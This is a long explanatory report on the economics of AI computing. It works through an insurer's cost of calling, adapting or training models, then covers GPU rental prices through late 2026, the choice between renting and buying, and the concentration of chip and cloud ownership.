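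The letters contain medical and financial details, so the insurer would have to check where they go. Amazon (2026) says that it does not use customers' requests to train models, and that customers can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock without sharing data with OpenAI. These are contractual promises, which a customer can't easily check. Google's cheaper deferred tier would suit letters that can wait until the next day, but it runs only on the company's global service, which may process a request in any of several regions. An insurer that has to keep its letters inside the European Union would need another option.

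Adapting an open-weight model gives the insurer more control. It would download the weights and continue the training on past letters, using the team that handled each one as the right answer. This would take little computing. Three passes through 20,000 letters make 36 million tokens. At roughly six FLOPs per weight per token, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or a little over one GPU-hour on an H100 at 40% utilisation. Skilled staff are harder to find than GPU time, and the insurer would need them to clean the data, notice that the injury team also received misdirected letters for years, test the model and keep it running.

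Running the adapted model would take very little GPU time. Inference takes about two FLOPs per weight per token, so the day's letters need 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which an H100 at 40% utilisation can do in about two minutes. (This estimate holds because the GPU can process all of a letter's tokens together and produces only a word or two in reply.) If the letters can wait until evening, the insurer can rent a GPU for a few minutes a day. But if staff need an answer as soon as a letter arrives, the GPU has to stay on, and the insurer would need about 3.6 million letters a day to keep it busy. The API provider keeps its GPUs busy with many customers' requests.

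Training a large language model from scratch would take far too much computing, but the insurer doesn't need one to sort letters into four piles. Training a network with 10 million weights on the same 20,000 letters would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. A good desktop processor could do that in 36 minutes at its peak speed, or in a few hours at a more realistic speed, so the insurer would need neither a GPU nor a cloud company. But the network would have learned only the words and patterns in those letters. It might handle routine motor claims well and fail on an unusual letter that a large model would sort correctly, and the insurer would have to supply new examples whenever it introduced a new kind of policy.

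| | Call a model | Adapt an open-weight model | Train a small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the letters go | To the cloud company | To machines the insurer rents or owns | Nowhere |
| Skills needed | Programming and testing | Machine learning and running GPU machines | Machine learning |
| As volume grows | The bill grows with every letter | The bill grows only when another GPU is needed | The cost hardly changes |
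| Time to a first version | Days | Weeks | Weeks |
| Depends on | The provider's prices, terms and choice of models | A supplier of GPUs | The insurer's own staff |

I expect most insurers with 5,000 letters a day to call a model first, and to adapt one later only if they can't send the letters outside the company or the volume grows a lot.

That order lets the insurer learn from the trial how accurate a large model can be before anyone spends months on an alternative. But it also exposes the insurer to changes in the service. For example, Google has announced that from January 2027 it will charge Gemini 4 customers extra for storing the parts of a request that they send repeatedly. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it.

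As a middle option, the customer can adapt a closed model on the cloud company's own platform. Google made this generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November 2026. The insurer would get a model fitted to its letters without managing any GPUs, but could run it only through Google.

### Neoclouds and machines on the premises

An insurer that adapts an open-weight model can run it on a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI accelerators. Neoclouds suit firms with engineers who can set up and run the machines, because most offer far fewer finished models than the hyperscalers do. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than $10 billion a year of model use charged by the token, while Oracle and the neoclouds sell almost none. Companies such as Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten specialise in hosting open-weight models and also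 charge by the token, so customers can use these models without renting a machine.

For many firms, where their data is stored matters more than which GPU they use. If the insurer already keeps its claims records with Microsoft, using a neocloud means copying letters to a second company, checking that company's security and paying a second bill. The extra work may be worthwhile for a firm that needs hundreds of GPUs for months, but it is hardly worthwhile for one that needs two minutes of computing a day.

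The insurer could also buy a server to keep on its own premises. *The Fragmentation of AI Infrastructure*, by the market-research firm TBR, lists the usual reasons for doing this: laws on where data may be held, the size of the data, the need for quick responses, and cost. TBR expects firms to use a mixture of cloud and on-premises machines, depending on their industry and size, but gives no figures for how many do. A purchased GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so buying suits firms with steady work. The owner also has to provide power and cooling, keep a spare in case the server fails, and replace the server when it becomes outdated.

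### Clouds as resellers

Much of what cloud platforms now sell was made by other companies. For years the three largest attracted customers mainly with different models: Amazon with Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft with OpenAI's models, and Google with both Claude and its own Gemini. Microsoft now sells Claude too. Amazon offered OpenAI's models to a limited group of customers in April 2026 and more generally from June, and added GPT-6 Astra in September. But in May 2026 no single cloud sold Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models together, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

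When the insurer uses Claude on Bedrock, it pays Amazon, but the legal seller is Anthropic, whose terms govern the use of the model. Anthropic counts the full price as its revenue, and Amazon receives a fee for the computing and a share of the sales. Anthropic gets access to Amazon's customers and can use Amazon's computing capacity without a long rental contract. Amazon takes the risk that customers won't buy enough to keep its machines busy, in return for a higher profit margin than it would earn by renting them out. Microsoft, by contrast, hosts and bills for some models under its own product terms.

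A business can often buy the same model directly from its developer, and Amazon charges the same rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as OpenAI does. But purchases through Amazon's Bedrock service count towards whatever the customer has already committed to spend with AWS, and the customer can keep its existing access controls, activity logs and monthly bill. For a large firm, this may save months of negotiation with a new supplier. It also means the firm does more business with one cloud company.

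Cloud platforms advertise large catalogues of AI models. Microsoft offers more than 11,000 and Google more than 200, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026). Customers seem to use very few of these models. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that at least 80 to 90% of Amazon Bedrock's customers use Anthropic's models, and that the most capable models bring in the vast majority of the industry's API revenue.

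Buyers of finished models also let the seller choose the chip. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in November 2025 that Amazon's own Trainium chips handled more than half of the tokens on Bedrock. Customers whose requests ran on Trainium still depended on Amazon, though not on GPUs. As more firms buy tokens instead of renting machines, they could become less dependent on GPUs and more dependent on the large clouds.

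### From training models to using them

Amazon's AI sales are clearly shifting towards finished models. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to such models, brought in 9% of AWS's AI revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 37% a year later, and they expected 53% in the following quarter. At Microsoft and Google, machine rental still made up more than 80% of AI revenue. These figures come from a financial model that SemiAnalysis sells to investors, since the companies don't publish such a breakdown.

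The figures don't measure the split between training and inference. Every token sold on Bedrock is inference, but customers who rent machines, such as OpenAI, use them for both. Inference must therefore account for more than 37% of AWS's AI revenue, and the large rental shares at Microsoft and Google could include a lot of inference too. TBR expects inference to be the larger market in the long run, but doesn't measure the change so far.

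An ordinary business, such as an insurer, doesn't need to train a large model. AI developers train a model once and spread the cost over all their customers, so most firms depend on training hardware only indirectly.

### How many businesses use AI and the cloud?

The best official figures on business use come from the European Union. The table shows the 2025 results from Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

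| EU businesses | Used AI | Bought cloud services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small and medium-sized | 19% | 52% |
| Large | 55% | 85% |
| All | 20% | 53% |

AI use rose quickly, from 13% of businesses in 2024. The most common use, at 12%, was analysing written language, the kind of work the insurer wants to do. Cloud services have spread more slowly, from 17.8% of businesses in 2014, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*. Most cloud customers buy much simpler services than AI, with 85% using the cloud for email and 72% for office software.

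National figures also show that larger firms are more likely to use AI and pay for cloud services. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 23% of firms in Germany with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 57% of the largest firms. The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia found that 40% of the country's small firms, 59% of medium-sized ones and 83% of large ones paid for cloud services.

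The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning any digital system that helps managers schedule or assess work, with or without AI. Because the figure includes systems without AI, it doesn't show that AI use has doubled since 2025. Most of these companies described their use as limited and experimental.

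Cloud customers would seem more likely to adopt AI, since they already have an account with a company that sells it. The US Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey offers some support. Nikolas Zolas, an economist at the bureau, and his colleagues found that most of the surveyed firms using AI also used the cloud. AI was still rare then, and the firms using it tended to be large.

Most cloud customers in the EU do not use AI, however. Among EU businesses, 20% use AI and 53% buy cloud services, so even if every AI user also bought cloud services, AI users would make up only 38% of cloud customers.

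It also does not show that using the cloud leads firms to adopt AI. Large firms are more likely to use both, but Eurostat's averages imply that only about 3% of the businesses are large, so size alone would produce only a small gap. If cloud use made no difference among firms in the same size group, about 20.7% of cloud customers and 19.3% of other firms would use AI. A wider gap would need another explanation. Firms with skilled technical staff may be quicker to adopt both. Some firms may start paying for the cloud because they want AI, and a subscription to a finished model may itself count as a cloud service. The link is also loose between countries. Italy had the second-highest cloud use in the EU, at 76%, but was not among the four countries with the highest AI use.

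Renting has removed the cost of buying hardware, one barrier Amazon described in 2010, but large EU firms are still nearly three times as likely as smaller ones to use AI. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) found that smaller firms lagged in every country examined. The association's president, Vladimír Dlouhý, writes in the foreword that firms also need skills, data, investment and changes in how they organise their work, most of which a cloud company can't rent to them.

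## What does it cost to train or adapt a model on rented GPUs?

At October 2026 rental prices, the GPU time to train a small language model costs between about $11,000 and a few million dollars, depending mainly on how much text the model learns from. Adapting an existing model can take less than $5 of GPU time. Most businesses therefore spend more on the people who do the work than on GPUs. The largest AI developers spend more on compute than on people, and Anthropic alone now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute.

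### From FLOPs to dollars

The cost of a training run follows from the amount of arithmetic, the speed of the chips and the rent:

cost = training FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the useful arithmetic one GPU does in an hour, or 3,600 seconds. At 40% utilisation, an H100 with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs an hour.

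Suppose a company trains a model with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens, the ratio of 20 tokens per weight that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. By the usual rule of six FLOPs per weight per token, that takes 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 4,100 GPU-hours on H100s. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The run would cost about $11,000 at the first price and $15,000 at the second. A single server with eight GPUs would finish it in about three weeks.

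A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, like the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, is only slightly larger but learns from more than 100 times as much text. Training it takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about 500,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.4 million to $1.8 million. Finishing in three weeks would take about 1,000 GPUs. Developers train small models on this much text because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

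Meta's model card for Llama 3 lists 1.3 million GPU-hours for the 8-billion-weight version, 2.6 times the formula's estimate. It lists 6.4 million for the 70-billion-weight version, compared with an estimate of 4.4 million.

| Job | H100 GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion weights, 140 billion tokens | 4,100 | $11,000 | $15,000 |
| 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 500,000 | $1.4 million | $1.8 million |
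| The same model, with Meta's reported hours | 1.3 million | $3.6 million | $4.6 million |

Attention accounts for some of the gap. Llama 3 8B was trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and at that length the attention step adds at most a quarter to the arithmetic. Most of the rest is probably lower utilisation. When it announced Llama 3, Meta reported a best result of just over 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, about 40% of the peak, but the reported hours imply an average of only 16% for the 8B model and 28% for the larger one. Meta doesn't break the hours down, so they may also include restarts or later stages of training. A skilled team reaches 40% when things go well, and halving the utilisation doubles the bill, so a company planning its first run should probably budget for at least twice the formula's estimate.

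### Adapting an existing model

Adapting an 8-billion-weight model to the insurer's claims letters, as in the previous section, takes about 1.2 GPU-hours and costs $3.30 to $4.30. A 70-billion-weight model would take about 11 GPU-hours and cost $29 to $37.

For jobs this small, memory matters more than arithmetic. At about 10 bytes per weight, the smaller model and its running averages fill all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory, leaving no room for intermediate results. The insurer could rent more GPUs or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, often less than 1% as many. The program then needs no running averages for the original weights, and it doesn't compute their gradients, which saves about a third of the arithmetic.

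Idle time can cost the insurer far more than training. If an engineer rents a server with eight GPUs and leaves it running through a 40-hour week while cleaning the data and fixing the program, the rent is $880 to $1,130, more than 250 times the cost of the training.

### Costs outside the formula

The formula covers the cost of one successful run. Before that run, a team usually tries several model sizes, data mixtures and training settings on a smaller scale. If these experiments use as much computing as the final run, the GPU bill for the 7-billion-weight model doubles to between $22,000 and $30,000. A run that goes wrong halfway, with no usable saved copy, adds half the cost of a full run.

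Storage and data transfer add little at this scale. The training text would take up roughly half a terabyte, and fifty saved copies of the model with its running averages would take up another 3.5 terabytes. Storing all of it costs about $80 a month at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Copying it to another company's machines costs about $360 at an assumed 9 cents per gigabyte. These charges would matter more to a company with thousands of times as much data.

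Staff cost far more than GPUs. An engineer whose pay and overheads come to $200,000 a year costs $33,000 for two months, at least twice the GPU bill for the final run. Lower GPU prices would therefore do little to make such a project affordable for a small company.

### Rental prices since 2023

The H100 has the longest useful price history of any current AI chip. The table shows its rental price in dollars per GPU-hour, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index combines prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces with a survey of contract prices. The last column gives the range of the middle half of prices that customers paid on one-year contracts.

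| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

In 2023 customers wanted far more H100s than Nvidia could supply. Rental prices then fell for two years as deliveries caught up and new companies entered the market. TrendForce, a market-research firm, relayed a Financial Times report that smaller companies made most of the cuts, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged. Most people in the industry expected prices to fall further once Nvidia delivered Blackwell, its next generation of GPUs, because it does the same work more cheaply.

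The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes this partly to demand for programs that write code or generate images and video. Memory chips had also become much more expensive, so makers of AI servers raised their prices, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres. By March, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. Some were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals, so it has good information but also benefits from a busy market.

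Rents stayed high through the summer. On 7 September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). That price comes from the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. By late November, H100 rents were nearly 60% higher than a year earlier. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) mentions tight credit as one possible reason, presumably because companies that can't borrow to buy chips have to rent them.

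Signs of a surplus then appeared. In the last week of November, SpaceX cut its hourly price for Blackwell GPUs in small clusters from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Parekh also reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which are H100s with more memory. SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, when the going rate was $6.53.

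On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks, according to a summary of its reporting in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The causes included a new US export rule, which left more chips for American customers, and rising financing costs and delays in building data centres, which had cooled AI companies' demand. Conversations with brokers, reported in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, suggest that some companies had also rented too much.

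Hourly rents had fallen much less. On 4 December, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) argued that demand was holding up, because a B200, one of the Blackwell GPUs, rented for $8.92 an hour on Ornn's index, up from $6.38 three months earlier. The same index had shown the B200 falling 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, but the 4 December price was still about 40% higher than in early September.

The fall in multi-year rents is also compatible with steady hourly rents, because a five-year rent depends on what both sides expect the chip to be worth over those five years, and supply is likely to grow quickly. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. But the figure of 30 to 40% comes from one outlet's reporting and covers only some chips. The one customer named in 财联社's summary, Eugene Cheah of Featherless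 AI, got three- to five-year contracts at 20% below October's average. It is too early to tell whether this is the start of a long decline or a brief adjustment.

### Why the price indices disagree

No exchange records every GPU rental, so each index covers a different part of the market. The prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) show the H200 rising 14.7% in the week to 28 November, while Parekh's account of the same month puts it down 16% since early November on Ornn's index. Timing may explain part of the difference, but two sound measures of the same chip's price can also differ for several other reasons.

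Advertised prices are usually higher than the prices customers pay. The October median of $3.53 came from 36 listings by 34 providers, and customers who negotiate or choose a cheaper provider pay less. The $2.74 index covers completed deals and gives more weight to high-volume rentals. Advertised prices also lag behind demand. According to SemiAnalysis, a provider typically keeps its on-demand price fixed for months while the share of its machines in use rises and falls, then changes the price in one step. When all the machines are taken, as they were in early 2026, no new customer can rent at the advertised price.

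Contract length also affects the price. Most GPUs are rented on contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices that never appear online. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price rose 38% while its composite index fell 1%. The composite gives extra weight to the hyperscalers, which rarely change their rates, so it might not show a rise that most customers renewing a contract would have noticed.

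A longer contract isn't always cheaper. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some firms were paying more than the on-demand rate to secure GPUs for the future, according to price curves from the data company Silicon Data. By the end of November, reported prices had fallen most on long contracts, which suggests that customers had become less worried about running out of GPUs.

The size of the cluster can raise or lower the price. Buyers of large quantities normally get a discount, and SpaceX had been charging small customers about $15 and large ones about the same as its new price of $10 to $12. But large training clusters with fast links are harder to find than the same number of separate servers. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the price cut for small clusters and said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive, a claim he had reason to make as a seller. The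 average price across small and large customers could fall even if the price of a training cluster rose.

A company should therefore budget using the price for the kind of rental it plans. For a three-week run on eight GPUs, that is the on-demand price. For a year of steady work, it is the one-year contract price. To rent 1,000 connected GPUs, the company needs quotes from the few companies that have them.

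### Renting or buying

Buying a GPU is cheaper than renting one on demand if the GPU is busy for more than a certain share of the time:

break-even share = (purchase price ÷ years of use + yearly running cost) ÷ (8,760 × hourly rent)

A year has 8,760 hours. The share of those hours that a GPU is busy is separate from its utilisation, since a GPU can be busy all day and still reach only 40% of its peak speed.

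Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor newsletter, puts the price of a B200 in late 2025 at about $40,000. Suppose the buyer also spends $20,000 per GPU on the rest of the server and the network, and $7,000 a year on power, space, repairs and interest. If the hardware lasts four years and has no resale value, each GPU costs $22,000 a year. The table shows how busy the GPU would have to be to break even at two rental prices for the B200, SemiAnalysis's composite price from around April 2026 and Ornn's price from early December.

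| Hourly rent for a B200 | Two years of use | Four years | Six years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3.68 | Never worth buying | 68% | 53% |
| $8.92 | 47% | 28% | 22% |

At the December rent of $8.92 per GPU-hour, owning a GPU for four years costs less than renting one if it is busy for more than 47 hours a week, or 28% of the time. That assumes the rent would stay the same for all four years. If it fell by a third every year, the break-even share would be 47%. Small buyers also have to pay someone to look after the machines. If half an engineer's time costs $100,000 a year, spreading that over eight GPUs raises the break-even share from 28% to 44%, while a company with thousands of GPUs would hardly notice the expense.

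With a reserved contract, the customer pays for idle hours too, just as an owner does. Owning costs $2.51 for every hour of the four years, whether or not the chip is in use, so it is cheaper than any four-year contract above that price. Rents were well above that in December, and 中财网 estimates that a cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months. Nine months of uninterrupted rental at $8.92 an hour would bring in about $59,000, close to the assumed $60,000 for the chip and its share of the server.

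Many firms rent at these prices anyway. Some need the GPUs for only a few weeks, and others can't borrow the money to buy them or have no building with enough power. Buying might also cost more by now, since Temple 8 expected higher memory prices to push the B200's price above $40,000 during 2026. A firm that expects rents to fall soon has another reason to delay buying, because the chip would lose value, while a short-term renter could switch to the lower price.

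### How fast do GPUs lose value?

The table's result depends heavily on how many years a GPU stays useful, and so do the cloud companies' reported profits. Companies depreciate their machines, meaning they spread the cost over the years they expect to use them. If a GPU and its share of the server cost $60,000, depreciation reduces profit by $20,000 a year over three years, but by only $10,000 a year over six. A company that assumes six years but has to replace its GPUs after three will have overstated its profit at first and will have to record a large loss later.

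Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in 2025 that the large technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming their chips would stay useful for too long. The usual argument is that Nvidia brings out a faster generation every year or two, and nobody will pay much for a chip when a newer one does the same work for less. Many financial analysts agreed, and SemiAnalysis recalls them criticising any cloud company that assumed a six-year life for its chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the company's chips durable, productive assets that people want to rent. Huang benefits if customers believe this, and Burry gains when share prices fall.

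H100 rents have supported each of them in turn. In the first half of 2023, a one-year contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour. By October 2025 the midpoint of the range had fallen by 44%, and another fall of that size would have made a six-year life hard to defend. But by April 2026 the midpoint had recovered to 79% of its 2023 level, and in September, four years after Nvidia released the chip, rents were still rising.

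Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) gives a reason older chips might keep their value. Open-weight models are now good enough for many tasks, and the cheapest suitable one costs about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model. People who run such models on rented machines can use whichever GPU gives the most tokens for the money, which may be an old one. Ornn sells data about the GPU market and runs a platform for trading in it, so it benefits if investors treat GPUs as lasting assets.

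The stronger objection is that 2026 was an unusual year. Customers turned to H100s because they could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips, so the recovery shows what an old GPU is worth during a shortage. In a surplus, owners would keep running old chips as long as the rent covered electricity and other running costs, which are a small part of the total cost. The chips would have a long working life, but the rent might never repay their purchase price. Owners short of electricity might replace them sooner, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

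Assuming six years therefore looks less excessive than it did in 2025, though no H100 has yet been in use that long. If the multi-year contract prices of late November are a good guide, the next two years will test that assumption much harder than 2026 did.

### What the largest developers spend

The formula also gives a rough price for the largest training runs. GPT-6 Astra's nearly 10²⁷ FLOPs would take about 700 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $1.9 billion at $2.74 an hour. OpenAI's real cost was probably different, since it used newer chips under long contracts. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. They expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027, and the estimate for Astra suggests they were about right.

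Even a run of that size is a modest part of a developer's budget. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends the price of the 7-billion-weight run about every nine seconds. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though OpenAI started from a higher level and had committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

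These companies also spend most of their money on compute, unlike the small project above. Awesome Capital's *compute costs more than talent in ai* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that compute made up 57 to 70% of spending in 2025 at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's share was the highest, at $6.8 billion out of $9.7 billion. At Z.ai, compute for research and training alone was 58% of all spending.

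The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable than one based on published accounts. Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown* starts from projections that The Information obtained in December 2025, of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion operating loss before certain charges. Adding the two gives the $9.7 billion. Even if the estimate were off by a billion dollars in either direction, compute would still be the largest expense.

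### Cheaper answers and larger bills

Much of this money pays for inference. Epoch AI estimates that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Better chips explain only a small part of this, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Most of the fall must come from smaller models that match older, larger ones, software that gets more out of each GPU, and competition between sellers.

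The cost of a token depends on the GPU's rent and how many tokens it produces in an hour. Temple 8 gives about 3,000 tokens a second for an H100 and 12,305 for a B200 working in 4-bit. At $2.95 an hour, EconoTimes' price for late November, the H100 produces a million tokens for 27 cents. The B200 costs three times as much to rent, at $8.92 an hour, but produces a million tokens for 20 cents. Both figures assume the GPU is always busy, and they fall within the 12 to 35 cents that Ornn Data calculates for people running open-weight models themselves.

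Token prices can fall while GPU rents rise. Between late August and late November, the rent for a B200 rose 48% and Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh. A company paying those rents and charging those prices would have needed to produce 2.9 times as many tokens per GPU-hour to keep the same margin. Anthropic's costs probably rose less, since it rents much of its capacity under longer contracts and also uses Google's and Amazon's chips. It may also have accepted lower margins.

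Total spending rises when use grows enough to outweigh falling prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic case of the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), customers bought 79% more tokens in November 2026 than in October at an average price 39% lower, so spending rose by only 8%, after growing 40% the month before. Had use grown by less than about 64%, spending would have fallen. The average price also drops when customers switch to cheaper models, so not all of the 39% came from price cuts.

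Some buyers don't use more tokens when prices fall. The insurer still receives 5,000 letters a day, about 21 million tokens a week, so cheaper tokens just reduce its bill. The growth in token use comes from new applications, especially agents that read and write a great deal as they work through long tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, used billions of tokens in one week of early 2026 at about $5 per million, or $5,000 per billion. At that price, the insurer's letters would have cost about $105 a week.

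## Who owns the chips and the clouds?

Five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power, and three of them collect 63% of what customers spend on cloud infrastructure. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI accelerators, another company does about 90% of the advanced packaging they need, and three companies make all their high-bandwidth memory. The large cloud companies also own stakes in the AI developers that rent from them. Since late 2025, a growing share of Nvidia's chips has gone to other buyers, though several of those buyers are also very large companies.

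### Chips owned and chips used

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares are based on computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, and count chips by owner regardless of who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about a quarter of the total and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%.

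| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 7 million | 35% |
| Chinese companies | 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3 million | 17% |

The figures for "everyone else" and for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are what is left after subtracting the other owners' figures from a total of about 20 million.

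Nobody publishes a list of who owns which chips, so Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue and estimated prices to estimate how many chips the company sold, then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. To split that half, Epoch AI relies on analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, whose estimates put Microsoft at about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 and Meta at about 11%. It then compares the results with each company's capital spending. Epoch AI raised Meta's share to 13% for 2025 because a constant 11% would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia's chips while investing heavily in AI.

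The estimate also allows for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price. Hyperscalers pay 90%, so they get about 6% more chips for their money than they would at the average price. Ownership of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips is easier to estimate, because Epoch AI assigns them all to the company that designed them.

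Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, and Nvidia's shipments of computing power nearly tripled in 2025, so the five companies' share is uncertain by several percentage points. An Epoch AI newsletter gives lower figures, from about 60% to about two thirds. Both sets of figures show a modest rise.

The Chinese share excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 0.3 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise the share to between 7% and 13%, still well below Google's. The share also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

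OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of AI compute but own very little hardware. Epoch AI estimates that they were using about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, respectively, at the end of 2025. Together with the AI labs of Google, Meta and SpaceX, they make up the five leading developers, which used about 6.1 million in total. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, probably only 12 to 16 million were running by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the five most likely used less than half of the compute in operation. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

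Use of compute could become more concentrated than its ownership. In the essay's simple illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

### Designing and making the chips

Nvidia's share of the market looks larger in dollars than in computing power. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites an estimate that a single firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. But Google's TPUs make up about a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI counts, which leaves at most about 80% for Nvidia, and less once chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei are included.

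Much of the difference comes from Nvidia's prices. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, more than double the year before. Its gross margin was about 75%, so it charged roughly four times what its products cost to supply. Google avoids most of that markup by designing its own chips. In 2025 Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs, about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year.

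Nvidia does not manufacture its chips. Akimitsu estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, does about 90% of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working accelerator. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, and the largest of them has about 57% of the market. A developer who moves from GPUs to TPUs still depends on these suppliers, because Google's chips need the same kinds of memory and packaging.

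Such suppliers can hurt their customers by raising prices or by failing to deliver. Akimitsu points out that a price rise matters only in proportion to the input's share of total cost. If a component makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling its price adds 1%. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, but the metal is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so the danger is losing the supply. Memory is a much larger part, so its price rises in 2026 made AI servers more expensive.

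### An index of concentration

Economists often compare markets using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so a market in which one firm has 70% and three others have 10% each scores 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

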